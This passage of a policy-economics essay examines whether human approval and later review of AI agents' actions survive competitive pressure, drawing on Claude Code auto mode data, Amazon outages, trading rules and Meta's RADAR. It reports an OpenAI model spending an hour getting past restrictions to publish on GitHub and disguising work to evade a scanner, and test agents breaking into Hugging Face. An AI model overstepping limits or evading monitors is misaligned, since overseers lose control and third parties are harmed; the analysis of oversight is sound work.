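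Unlike a shop whose own agent makes a mistake, the banks did not build or choose these agents. Still, a bank that covers the losses from fewer errors has less reason to check transactions itself. The customer has more reason to want an agent that asks before it moves money, and agent makers might compete to offer that. This works only if customers know the terms and can judge an approval prompt better than the tired users in earlier studies.

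Courts and legislators can limit these transfers. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual legal limits on a customer's losses from unauthorised transactions at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, provided the customer gives adequate notice. It is less clear whether a payment is unauthorised when the customer gave the agent access but never wanted that payment, and the banks are trying to settle this in their favour through their new terms.

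In June 2026, however, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for false answers in its AI search summaries, a ruling that is open to appeal (DPA, *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case*, 2026). The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026).

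### An approver to take the blame

A firm can also shift blame to its own staff. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The nearest human operator absorbs the harm and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. A column in The Observer applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

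At the online shop, this could be an engineer who has to approve thirty deployments an hour. If each approval takes 20 seconds and the engineer's time costs $48 an hour, each approval costs about 27 cents. If 1 deployment in 10,000 is harmful, the firm spends about $2,700 on approvals for each harmful one. The approvals pay for themselves if having somebody to blame saves the firm more than that per incident, even if the engineer never stops a harmful deployment.

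Blaming the engineer won't usually protect the firm from a claim for damages, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. But it may protect the managers who set the engineer's pace, or help the firm argue that it took reasonable care. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest warns that a duty to oversee AI can make a human overseer a "liability sponge" for defects in the system, because a person who cannot meaningfully oversee the system breaches that duty just by operating it.

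From outside, this checkpoint looks the same as one where the engineer has an hour, the relevant records and the authority to refuse, because both leave a name and a time in the log. A firm could tell them apart by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and counting how many the approver catches. But a firm that mainly wants somebody to blame has a reason to avoid the test, because a court could later treat a low catch rate as evidence that the approver never had a real chance to catch mistakes.

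## What has happened to approvals so far

The three views lead to different predictions. If competition forces firms to drop approvals, we should see firms drop them soon after their competitors do, including some that managers consider worth keeping. If automated reviewers are the natural replacement, software checks should take over where people stop approving. If firms keep the approvals whose benefits justify the time and money they take, approvals should disappear from low-stakes, reversible steps and return after expensive failures.

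Approvals can also disappear for reasons unrelated to competition. A developer working alone on a hobby project may turn off the prompts to avoid waiting, or answer so many that he stops reading them. Usage data show one fewer approval in every case, so it matters who removed the check and what, if anything, restored it.

### Users who stop approving

The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a period before auto mode existed. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to loosen that default, and no automated reviewer reviewed actions in their place.

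The higher figure comes from unusually heavy users. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing to drop approvals from the beginning, in which case experience explains less of the difference than it seems to.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Software suits this kind of supervision because developers can test and compare the results before releasing them.

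But an interruption is a poor substitute for an approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but most of the listed reasons concern getting the task done. Interruptions are also rare compared with actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each user message set off around 10 actions. At that rate, someone who interrupts 9% of turns does so about once every 110 actions.

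Competition doesn't explain the longest unattended runs very well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the agent's turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that many new users joined, which changed the mix, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second explanation is right, people left the agent alone for longest on hobby projects, where they had no competitors.

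Growing trust is another possible cause. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users whom Claude rated as experts at their task set off 12 actions per message, compared with 5 for novices. Under the break-even rule, people should check less as errors become rarer, so an expert who writes a precise instruction and has seen the agent succeed many times may be right to do so. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

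When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people have some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. This is consistent with the effect of delays from waiting for approval, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also means that people are less often involved where the work is harder to understand. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

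In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By then, 49.5% of active terminal users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Users who still saw permission prompts also rejected a smaller share of them. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts, and its August figure was 97%. If users were exempting routine commands and reviewing only doubtful ones, the rejection rate would probably have risen. Fatigue could explain the fall, but agents may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or users who rejected many prompts may have switched to auto mode.

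### A new default

At first, users dropped approvals one at a time. During 2026, Anthropic changed the setting for nearly everybody who had not chosen one.

| Date in 2026 | Change to auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Opens as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Becomes available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
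| By 28 September | Is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week |

*Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the September date and describes the wider default as already in place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that default's scope. The October step matters because it extends automated approval beyond programming to apps whose users may be less able to judge what an agent is about to do.

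In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, starts new tasks in "Automatically approve" mode by default on the smaller plans but not on Enterprise plans. Anthropic has also made a small move back towards approval. Some scripts that ran Claude Code unattended used to start in auto mode, but from version 2.1.302 they start in Manual mode unless somebody specifies otherwise.

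A default mostly affects people who never chose a setting. People who had made bypass mode their default keep it, although Claude Code may show them a one-time prompt to switch. At first, the August change therefore replaced human approval with automated review for people who still had it, more than it added review for people who had none. Anthropic did remove one reason to stay in bypass mode by no longer charging subscribers for the extra text that the automated reviewer processes.

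Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without pausing for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. In February, Anthropic had described an agent's own pauses as an important kind of oversight, and found that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users in auto mode may therefore lose some of these questions as well as the approval prompts.

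Anthropic gives fatigue as its main reason for auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented as a safer way to run long tasks than skipping permissions altogether. Gusto adopted it because tired engineers were turning to bypass mode. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also give fatigue as the reason for building it. Auto-review interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

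Rivalry could explain why two competitors made the same change, but they may also both have noticed that users were inattentive. Anthropic's August announcement offers some support for each explanation, because in it the company advertises both 25% more pull requests and better protection than OpenAI's Codex against hostile instructions. OpenAI still asks the user for approval by default, so the makers of coding agents have not so far converged on removing human approval. The two that moved away from it replaced it with an automated check, while users who turned off approvals on their own often had no check in their place.

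### Firms that expect to keep approvals

Businesses seemed to become less willing to remove human approval in the summer of 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on monthly polls by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked whether firms let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. In July, 75% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said their firm already allowed this for some changes or was building towards it within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

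The August figure combines the 32% of firms with agents that already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or tasks and the 24% that were working towards it. The fall could reflect firms dropping their plans, so it doesn't show that any firm restored human approval.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with autonomous agents. In a random sample of 118, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. VentureBeat says the rise from 20% to 42% is statistically significant. But the respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the two months drew on different people. A larger share of the August group made the final decision on buying AI, 53% compared with 44%. This difference can't explain the whole change, because the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among these decision-makers,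 from 88% to 61%.

Other answers suggest that the samples differed in unmeasured ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Firms rarely adopt software that fast, so some of the swing probably reflects differences in who answered. July also looks less typical when compared with an earlier wave. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), based on 157 enterprises, put the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes at about two thirds. The fall from that wave to August is roughly half as large as the fall from July.

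The reason for the change is also unclear. Rising failures could explain it, since 61% of the August respondents whose firms test agents before deployment said that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed customers within the past year. But VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found in July that firms hurt by a misleading evaluation were the most likely to remove people. This may be because firms that use agents heavily have both more failures and more automation.

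When VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most, 31% chose human review in July and 30% in August. If many firms had decided between the two surveys to keep people in place, that share should have risen.

Another survey reports much more autonomy. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), 59.5% of 200 leaders at large North American organisations said they were already running agents autonomously in production. Caylent sells cloud and AI services and commissioned the research. The 59.5% may also include leaders whose agents still stop for a few approvals. Only 43% of the leaders surveyed were piloting, deploying or considering agents that write and commit code on their own, so many of the 59.5% must have meant other work, such as testing or responding to incidents.

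*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how their firms approve and control it. That 87% could include managers who find approvals too slow as well as those who find them too weak.

### Amazon after the outages

Amazon is the best-known firm said to have brought approvals back. In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes. An employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, according to GeekWire. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, but The Stack reports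 that it then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Amazon didn't say who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. One kept customers from the checkout for six hours. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, and articles such as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the claim.

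Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that reports of required senior sign-off were also false. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. It says an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code was not the cause.

Internal documents complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a briefing that originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and says somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, the executive in charge wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335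 critical systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it.

These reports are consistent with Amazon's denial if the two-review rule applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The claim about senior engineers remains disputed. There is better evidence that Amazon tightened human review of its most important retail systems, at least for 90 days, because of expensive failures. A retailer that can't take orders for six hours notices immediately and bears much of the loss itself, so one would expect it to restore a check without being told to.

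It is harder to establish what weakened review beforehand. Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use AI tools and had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. Both could leave less time for checking, and competition may well have encouraged both, but none of these reports describes Amazon dropping a review because a rival had done so. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes.

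### Fast traders and their brokers

Stock trading offers a clearer case of rivalry. Only a broker that belongs to an exchange can send orders to it, so other traders use a broker's access. In the 2000s, some American brokers let fast traders send orders directly to the exchange under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. People in the industry called this naked access.

These traders made money by reaching a price before anyone else, so even a check lasting a fraction of a second could make them miss a trade. A broker that insisted on the check risked losing the customer to a broker that didn't. The two-shop game fits this market much better than it fits online shops. A faulty trading program could also run up losses larger than the trader or the broker could pay, so the risk spread beyond the firms that took it.

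In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5. Brokers must have checks that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer. Since the rule binds every broker with market access, none can attract customers by omitting the checks.

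The rule restored an automated check. The SEC didn't require human approval, and no person could have approved thousands of orders a second. The case supports the view that competition can remove safeguards and a common rule can restore them, but it offers little hope for human approval of rapid, routine actions. It also qualifies the claim that competition threatens automated reviewers much less than human ones, because firms may drop even a software check when a fraction of a second decides who gets the business.

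The rule also did not prevent every failure. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, where an old, unused function began sending millions of orders. No second technician reviewed the deployment, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. The SEC also found the firm's automated controls inadequate and fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

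At the $4 per approval assumed earlier, a second look would have paid for itself if it prevented one such disaster in 115 million deployments. That judgement relies on hindsight, and few errors cost nearly as much. Knight was preparing for a new exchange programme that opened that morning, so a deadline may have played a part, but the missing procedure suggests ordinary neglect at least as much.

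### Approval by outsiders

Software firms were arguing about human approval long before AI agents wrote code. Many required changes to be approved by a senior manager or by a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes before they go live. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents whose organisations required such outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least reliable performers. The report comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google. DORA also found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failed changes.

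The likely explanation is that approvers catch few faults. A committee member who has never seen the code can check that the form is complete but is unlikely to find a fault in the code. Waiting for approval can also add risk, because changes pile up and a large release is harder to test and repair than a small one.

The finding is a correlation from a survey of people describing their own organisations. Banks and hospitals are more likely to have both approval boards and old systems that are slow to change. If firms with riskier systems adopt boards more often, boards could be reducing failures even if firms with and without them fail at the same rate.

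DORA advises teams to have a colleague review each change during development and to let automated tests reject bad changes later. A firm that followed this advice would remove a committee because it caught too little, whether or not a rival had done so first, and would keep a human approver who understood the code. Mandatory sign-off by a senior engineer from outside the team would be closer to what DORA found inadequate. Amazon's peer reviews could work better if the peers know the system, though two hurried reviewers may each assume the other has read the change.

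### Telling the causes apart

The most useful missing data would follow the same firms over time. For each checkpoint, a firm would record when it was removed or restored, how many harmful actions it had been stopping, and what each approval cost. If a firm removed a checkpoint that stopped almost nothing, the break-even rule explains the decision. If it removed one that was saving it money, and did so soon after a competitor became faster, rivalry is a better explanation. A firm could also remove a checkpoint because the harm falls on others, so it would also need to record who paid for past mistakes.

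The timing of dropped approvals would be misleading evidence of competitive pressure on its own, because a new model or default setting reaches competing firms in the same week. Researchers could compare firms that use the same agent but face different amounts of competition. For example, if online shops dropped deployment approvals much sooner than public agencies doing similar work with the same tools, that would suggest competition was a cause. The comparison would only work if both had similar amounts to lose from a bad deployment.

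An experiment could test whether users switch to bypass mode because of fatigue or convenience. An agent's maker could give some users fewer prompts and others the same number with less waiting, then count how many in each group switch. If fatigue is the cause, fewer prompts should reduce switching, and the users who keep approvals on should catch more dangerous commands planted as a test. If the wait is the cause, shorter waits should reduce switching even though users answer as many prompts as before.

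Auto mode became the default on the smaller plans in August and on Enterprise plans several weeks later, so similar developers worked under different defaults in the meantime. This gives Anthropic some of what it would need to estimate the effect of the default itself, by comparing how each group's incidents and finished work changed. It could also count how many people switched back to Manual mode, and check whether they worked on systems where a mistake would have had serious consequences.

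## Whether review after the fact survives market pressure

Asynchronous review doesn't make agents wait, so it doesn't slow a firm down relative to a rival that reviews nothing. But it still takes human time, because judging an action the next day takes about as long as judging it before it runs.

Review after the fact can fail if reviewers fall behind. Even if they keep up, they may find the harm too late to do much about it.

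### How much work goes unexamined

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the size of the backlog:

work outstanding = arrival rate × delay

Suppose a firm runs a hundred agents, each producing 20 actions an hour that somebody should review. If people examine each action eight hours after it happens, 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 actions are unexamined at any moment. This calculation uses Little's law, which requires only that the backlog isn't growing over time. The queueing formula used earlier for approvals needed assumptions about how requests arrive and how long decisions take.

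If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, those 16,000 actions include about 16 harmful ones that nobody has found. Cutting the delay to half an hour reduces the backlog to 1,000 actions, of which about one is harmful. The reviewers' work stays the same, because at a minute per action the firm needs the equivalent of 33 people reading without a break whether the delay is half an hour or eight hours.

With only 30 people, the backlog grows by 200 actions an hour for as long as the agents run. An approval checkpoint would make the agents wait for an answer, but under asynchronous review they keep acting.

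Competition therefore puts pressure on the cost of review instead of its speed. At the $48 an hour each assumed earlier, the reviewers cost about $1,600 an hour in total, and a rival without them can charge less. Asynchronous review can also easily lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Somebody has to change a setting to remove a checkpoint, but later review stops as soon as the staff are too busy to do it. The agents finish just as quickly, and any harm appears later.

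### When a late discovery is good enough

Late review works well when errors are independent and reversible. Suppose the shop's agents write product descriptions. If one description gives the wrong size for a table, the others are still correct, and an editor can fix the mistake in a minute. An eight-hour delay before review might lead to a few returned tables.

Review after the fact works badly when actions build on one another. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's prices in the wrong currency, then uses them to set the shop's own prices, order stock and plan a sale. By the time a reviewer finds the error eight hours later, the agent has taken up to 160 further actions that may depend on it, and other agents may have used the same prices. The reviewer then has to work out which actions to undo and in what order.

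For an irreversible action, such as a payment to a fraudster, later review can only help the firm recover some of the money and prevent a repeat. The earlier break-even rule needs one more term to cover this:

chance that the action is harmful × catch rate × share of the loss still avoidable × loss > cost of review

In the earlier example, where 1 action in 10,000 was harmful, careful approval at $4 per request paid for itself if each harmful action caused a loss of more than about $44,000. Suppose later review costs only $2 per action, because no agent has to wait and the reviewer chooses when to read. If later review can still prevent half the loss, the threshold remains about $44,000. If it can prevent only a tenth, the threshold rises to about $222,000.

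Publication is hard to undo even when somebody notices quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit on GitHub, and the model spent an hour getting past its restrictions to post there. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A reviewer could have prevented the publication by checking during that hour, but not by reading the log the next morning.

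### A week to identify the agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

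That was seven days after the peak ended. If the hundred agents in the earlier example worked around the clock, a seven-day delay would leave 336,000 actions unexamined.

Faster review achieves little if the person who sees a warning lets the agents continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers 23 days after the alert. It has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

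The delay also left time for further harm. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents began a separate intrusion into the company's own internal systems on 19 July.

These agents were in research evaluations, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, and there is no sign that OpenAI planned to have people read every action. The incident therefore doesn't measure how quickly ordinary asynchronous review finds harm. But OpenAI knows more about agents than most firms that use them, so a shop or a bank shouldn't assume it would notice harm sooner.

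### Monitoring while the agent works

A firm can shorten the delay by having software watch the agent and call a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI did this for the model that published its results on GitHub, a model built to work alone for very long periods. After that publication and other failures in limited internal use, OpenAI paused access to the model. It concluded that checking single actions was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

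OpenAI then built an automated monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

The agent normally doesn't wait under this arrangement, but a person can still step in before the work is finished. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing in the replays. In the several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

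OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A monitor protects only the runs that a firm connects to it, and the account covers only internal use of one model. The attack came from evaluation runs in which, Forlini reports, monitoring failed to alert the researchers.

Pausing was also easier for OpenAI than it would be for many firms, because the model had no paying customers who might switch to a rival. False alarms slow work down, as approvals do. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. It says it is trying to do this without weakening them, but a firm under more commercial pressure could make the same adjustment with less care.

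### Passing review to other agents

When reviewers can't keep up, a firm can hand their work to agents. The OpenAI team that had Codex write its product went furthest. Lopopolo writes that as the agents produced more code, human testing became the bottleneck, and over time the team moved "almost all review effort" to agents. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they approve it.

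Lopopolo also says that the team's code repository has "minimal blocking merge gates", meaning that few checks can hold up a merge. But automated tests still enforce strict rules about how the parts of the program fit together, and background agents regularly look for poor code and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

The background agents replaced the team's Friday clean-ups, in which people reviewed the work after the fact but couldn't keep up. After five months, Lopopolo didn't yet know whether a program written entirely by agents would stay coherent over several years. Late discovery does the most harm when the fault is a loss of coherence, because every new feature may build on it.

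### A company that doubled its output

Other firms have kept human reviewers but given them much more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

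By April 2026, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate, which excludes changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

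The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People at this company usually reviewed code before it was merged, but they faced the same shortage of time as people who review it afterwards. The table gives approximate figures, calculated by applying the published percentages to every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

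| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing and commented on more pull requests, but the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

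Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. This time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved mainly because more work bypassed careful human review.

He and colleagues don't say whether rivals influenced the company's goal. But the case shows how an output target can weaken review even if nobody intends it to. The company measured success by merged pull requests, so a pull request that nobody read counted as much as one an engineer studied for an hour.

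### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change also fell slightly. The thinner review may still have been good enough, or these measures may be too coarse to detect the damage.

The merge rate offers little help, because a more lenient review lets more bad code through. Reverts are more informative, but they depend on several things at once:

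revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that developers fix by reverting

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and developers notice half of those and revert half of the ones they notice. The revert rate for faulty changes is then 1% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but developers notice only a quarter of the faulty changes, and still revert half of the ones they notice, the rate is still 1%.

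Developers may also repair a fault with new code instead of undoing the old change. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer were 2.6 times their earlier level, and all pull requests per developer were 1.8 times theirs. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones that AI had introduced.

The researchers checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of their own AI-written pull requests than after their other ones, but they were also more likely to open a new feature. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. This is evidence against a wave of quick repairs, but the test can't link a fix to the change that caused the fault, and it misses repairs by anyone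 other than the original developer.

Human reviewers may also never have caught many of these faults. Both before and after the surge, they approved about half of all pull requests without a written comment. If these silent approvals caught little, the company could skip many of them without affecting reverts.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, which the data support. Slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands, wouldn't appear in these measures. A firm could measure what human review contributes by randomly assigning some pull requests to careful review and others to none, then counting the faults found over the following year.

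### Sorting changes by risk

Meta chooses which code changes people need to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and that AI agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. The share that someone reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

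Meta's system, RADAR, first excludes some changes, such as those to open-source code or to code covered by financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely each remaining change is to cause a problem in live systems. A language model also checks the code and must rate every part of the change safe with high confidence. Changes that fail go to a human reviewer.

If a developer's change passes, the developer can merge it at once and leave human review until later. A change that meets stricter criteria needs no human review. Most passing changes from automated sources can merge without human review, but only after a delay in which someone can object.

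RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 when Adams and colleagues wrote. Its changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live systems) at a fiftieth of the rate. But the system picks safe changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them.

Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes would cause incidents at 6 times the average rate, and unflagged changes at 0.44 times the average. Selection alone would make the unflagged changes look more than 13 times safer, even if review made no difference to either group.

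Meta has also loosened the system over time. It raised one risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. Reverts and incidents stayed low, and Adams and colleagues present this as a careful adjustment. They don't claim that the new threshold kept those numbers low, since other parts of the system were changing too. Each organisation within Meta can also set its own threshold, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for changes written by bots, leaving the decision to the language model.

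### Full review, random samples and risk scores

Two common ways to review less are sorting by risk and reading a random sample. The table compares them for the hundred agents, which take 16,000 actions in an eight-hour day, 16 of them harmful. Reading an action takes one minute and costs 80 cents, and reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful actions they read. The last row assumes a risk score as good as the one in Meta's example.

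| What people read | Actions read | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions never seen | Cost per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16,000 | 16 | 0 | $889 |
| A random 5% | 800 | 0.8 | 15.2 | $889 |
| A random 10% | 1,600 | 1.6 | 14.4 | $889 |
| The riskiest 10% | 1,600 | 9.6 | 6.4 | $148 |

Reviewers who check a random 5% of actions never see 95% of the harmful ones. The firm also saves 95% of the cost of review, so it pays the same for each harmful action found. If reviewers use a good risk score to choose the same number of actions, they find six times as many harmful ones.

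Reviewing only the actions with the highest risk scores might even catch more than reviewing all of them. Testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If people who had to read all 16,000 actions became as inattentive as those testers, they would catch about 2 of the 16 dangerous ones. People who read only the tenth with the highest scores and stayed careful would catch between 8 and 9.

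Random samples are better suited to errors that repeat. If an agent makes the same mistake 14 times, a 5% sample has about an even chance of catching at least one, and if it makes the mistake 45 times, the chance is 90%. Sampling is therefore useful for wrong product descriptions, which the shop can then correct together, but it does little to prevent a single large payment from going to the wrong account.

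A random sample can also reveal what the risk score misses. Suppose reviewers read the riskiest 10% of actions and a random 5% of the rest. The random sample would add 720 actions a day, including a harmful one about every three days. Without the sample, the firm could keep believing that the low-scoring actions were safe. The danger is greater if agents learn what the check overlooks, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised part of its work to get past an automated scanner.

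Reviewers should sample whole sessions where they can. Suppose a harmful outcome takes five actions in one session, and a reviewer would recognise it only by reading all five. A 5% sample of actions would include all five about once in 3 million cases, while a 5% sample of sessions would include them once in 20. However, a whole session takes longer to review than a single action.

### Conditions for review to last

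Competition gives a firm no reason to drop review that costs less than the losses it prevents. In the table, reviewing the riskiest tenth meets this condition if each catch saves the firm more than $148. Reviewing the other 90% as well would cost about $2,000 per additional catch, because harmful actions are much rarer there.

As with approvals, a firm keeps less review when others bear much of the harm. If catching a problem late still prevents $3,000 of harm, reading everything is worth the cost. But a firm that would have paid for only a fifth of that harm saves $600 per catch, so it will read only the riskiest tenth.

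The harm also has to stay reversible until someone reviews the action. A firm can sometimes arrange this by letting the agent continue but delaying the effects of its actions, as Meta does before it merges some automated changes. The online shop's agent could issue refunds all day while the payment system holds each one for an hour, so reviewers could cancel a wrong refund before any money moved. This wouldn't help if the agent's next step depended on the refund having arrived, or if customers would switch to a shop that refunded them immediately.

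A firm also needs to keep the agents from acting faster than reviewers can check their work. Meta limits how many changes RADAR can merge each day from each of its standard automated tasks, with caps that range from 10 to 2,000. The firm could similarly limit how many of the hundred agents' actions are waiting for review. If the agents had to stop once 1,000 actions were waiting, Little's law implies that reviewers would have to finish checking each action within half an hour of when it was taken, on average, to keep all the agents running. Whenever the reviewers fell behind, the agents would have to wait for people again. That would slow the firm down, and competition would give it the same reason to raise the limit as to remove an approval checkpoint.

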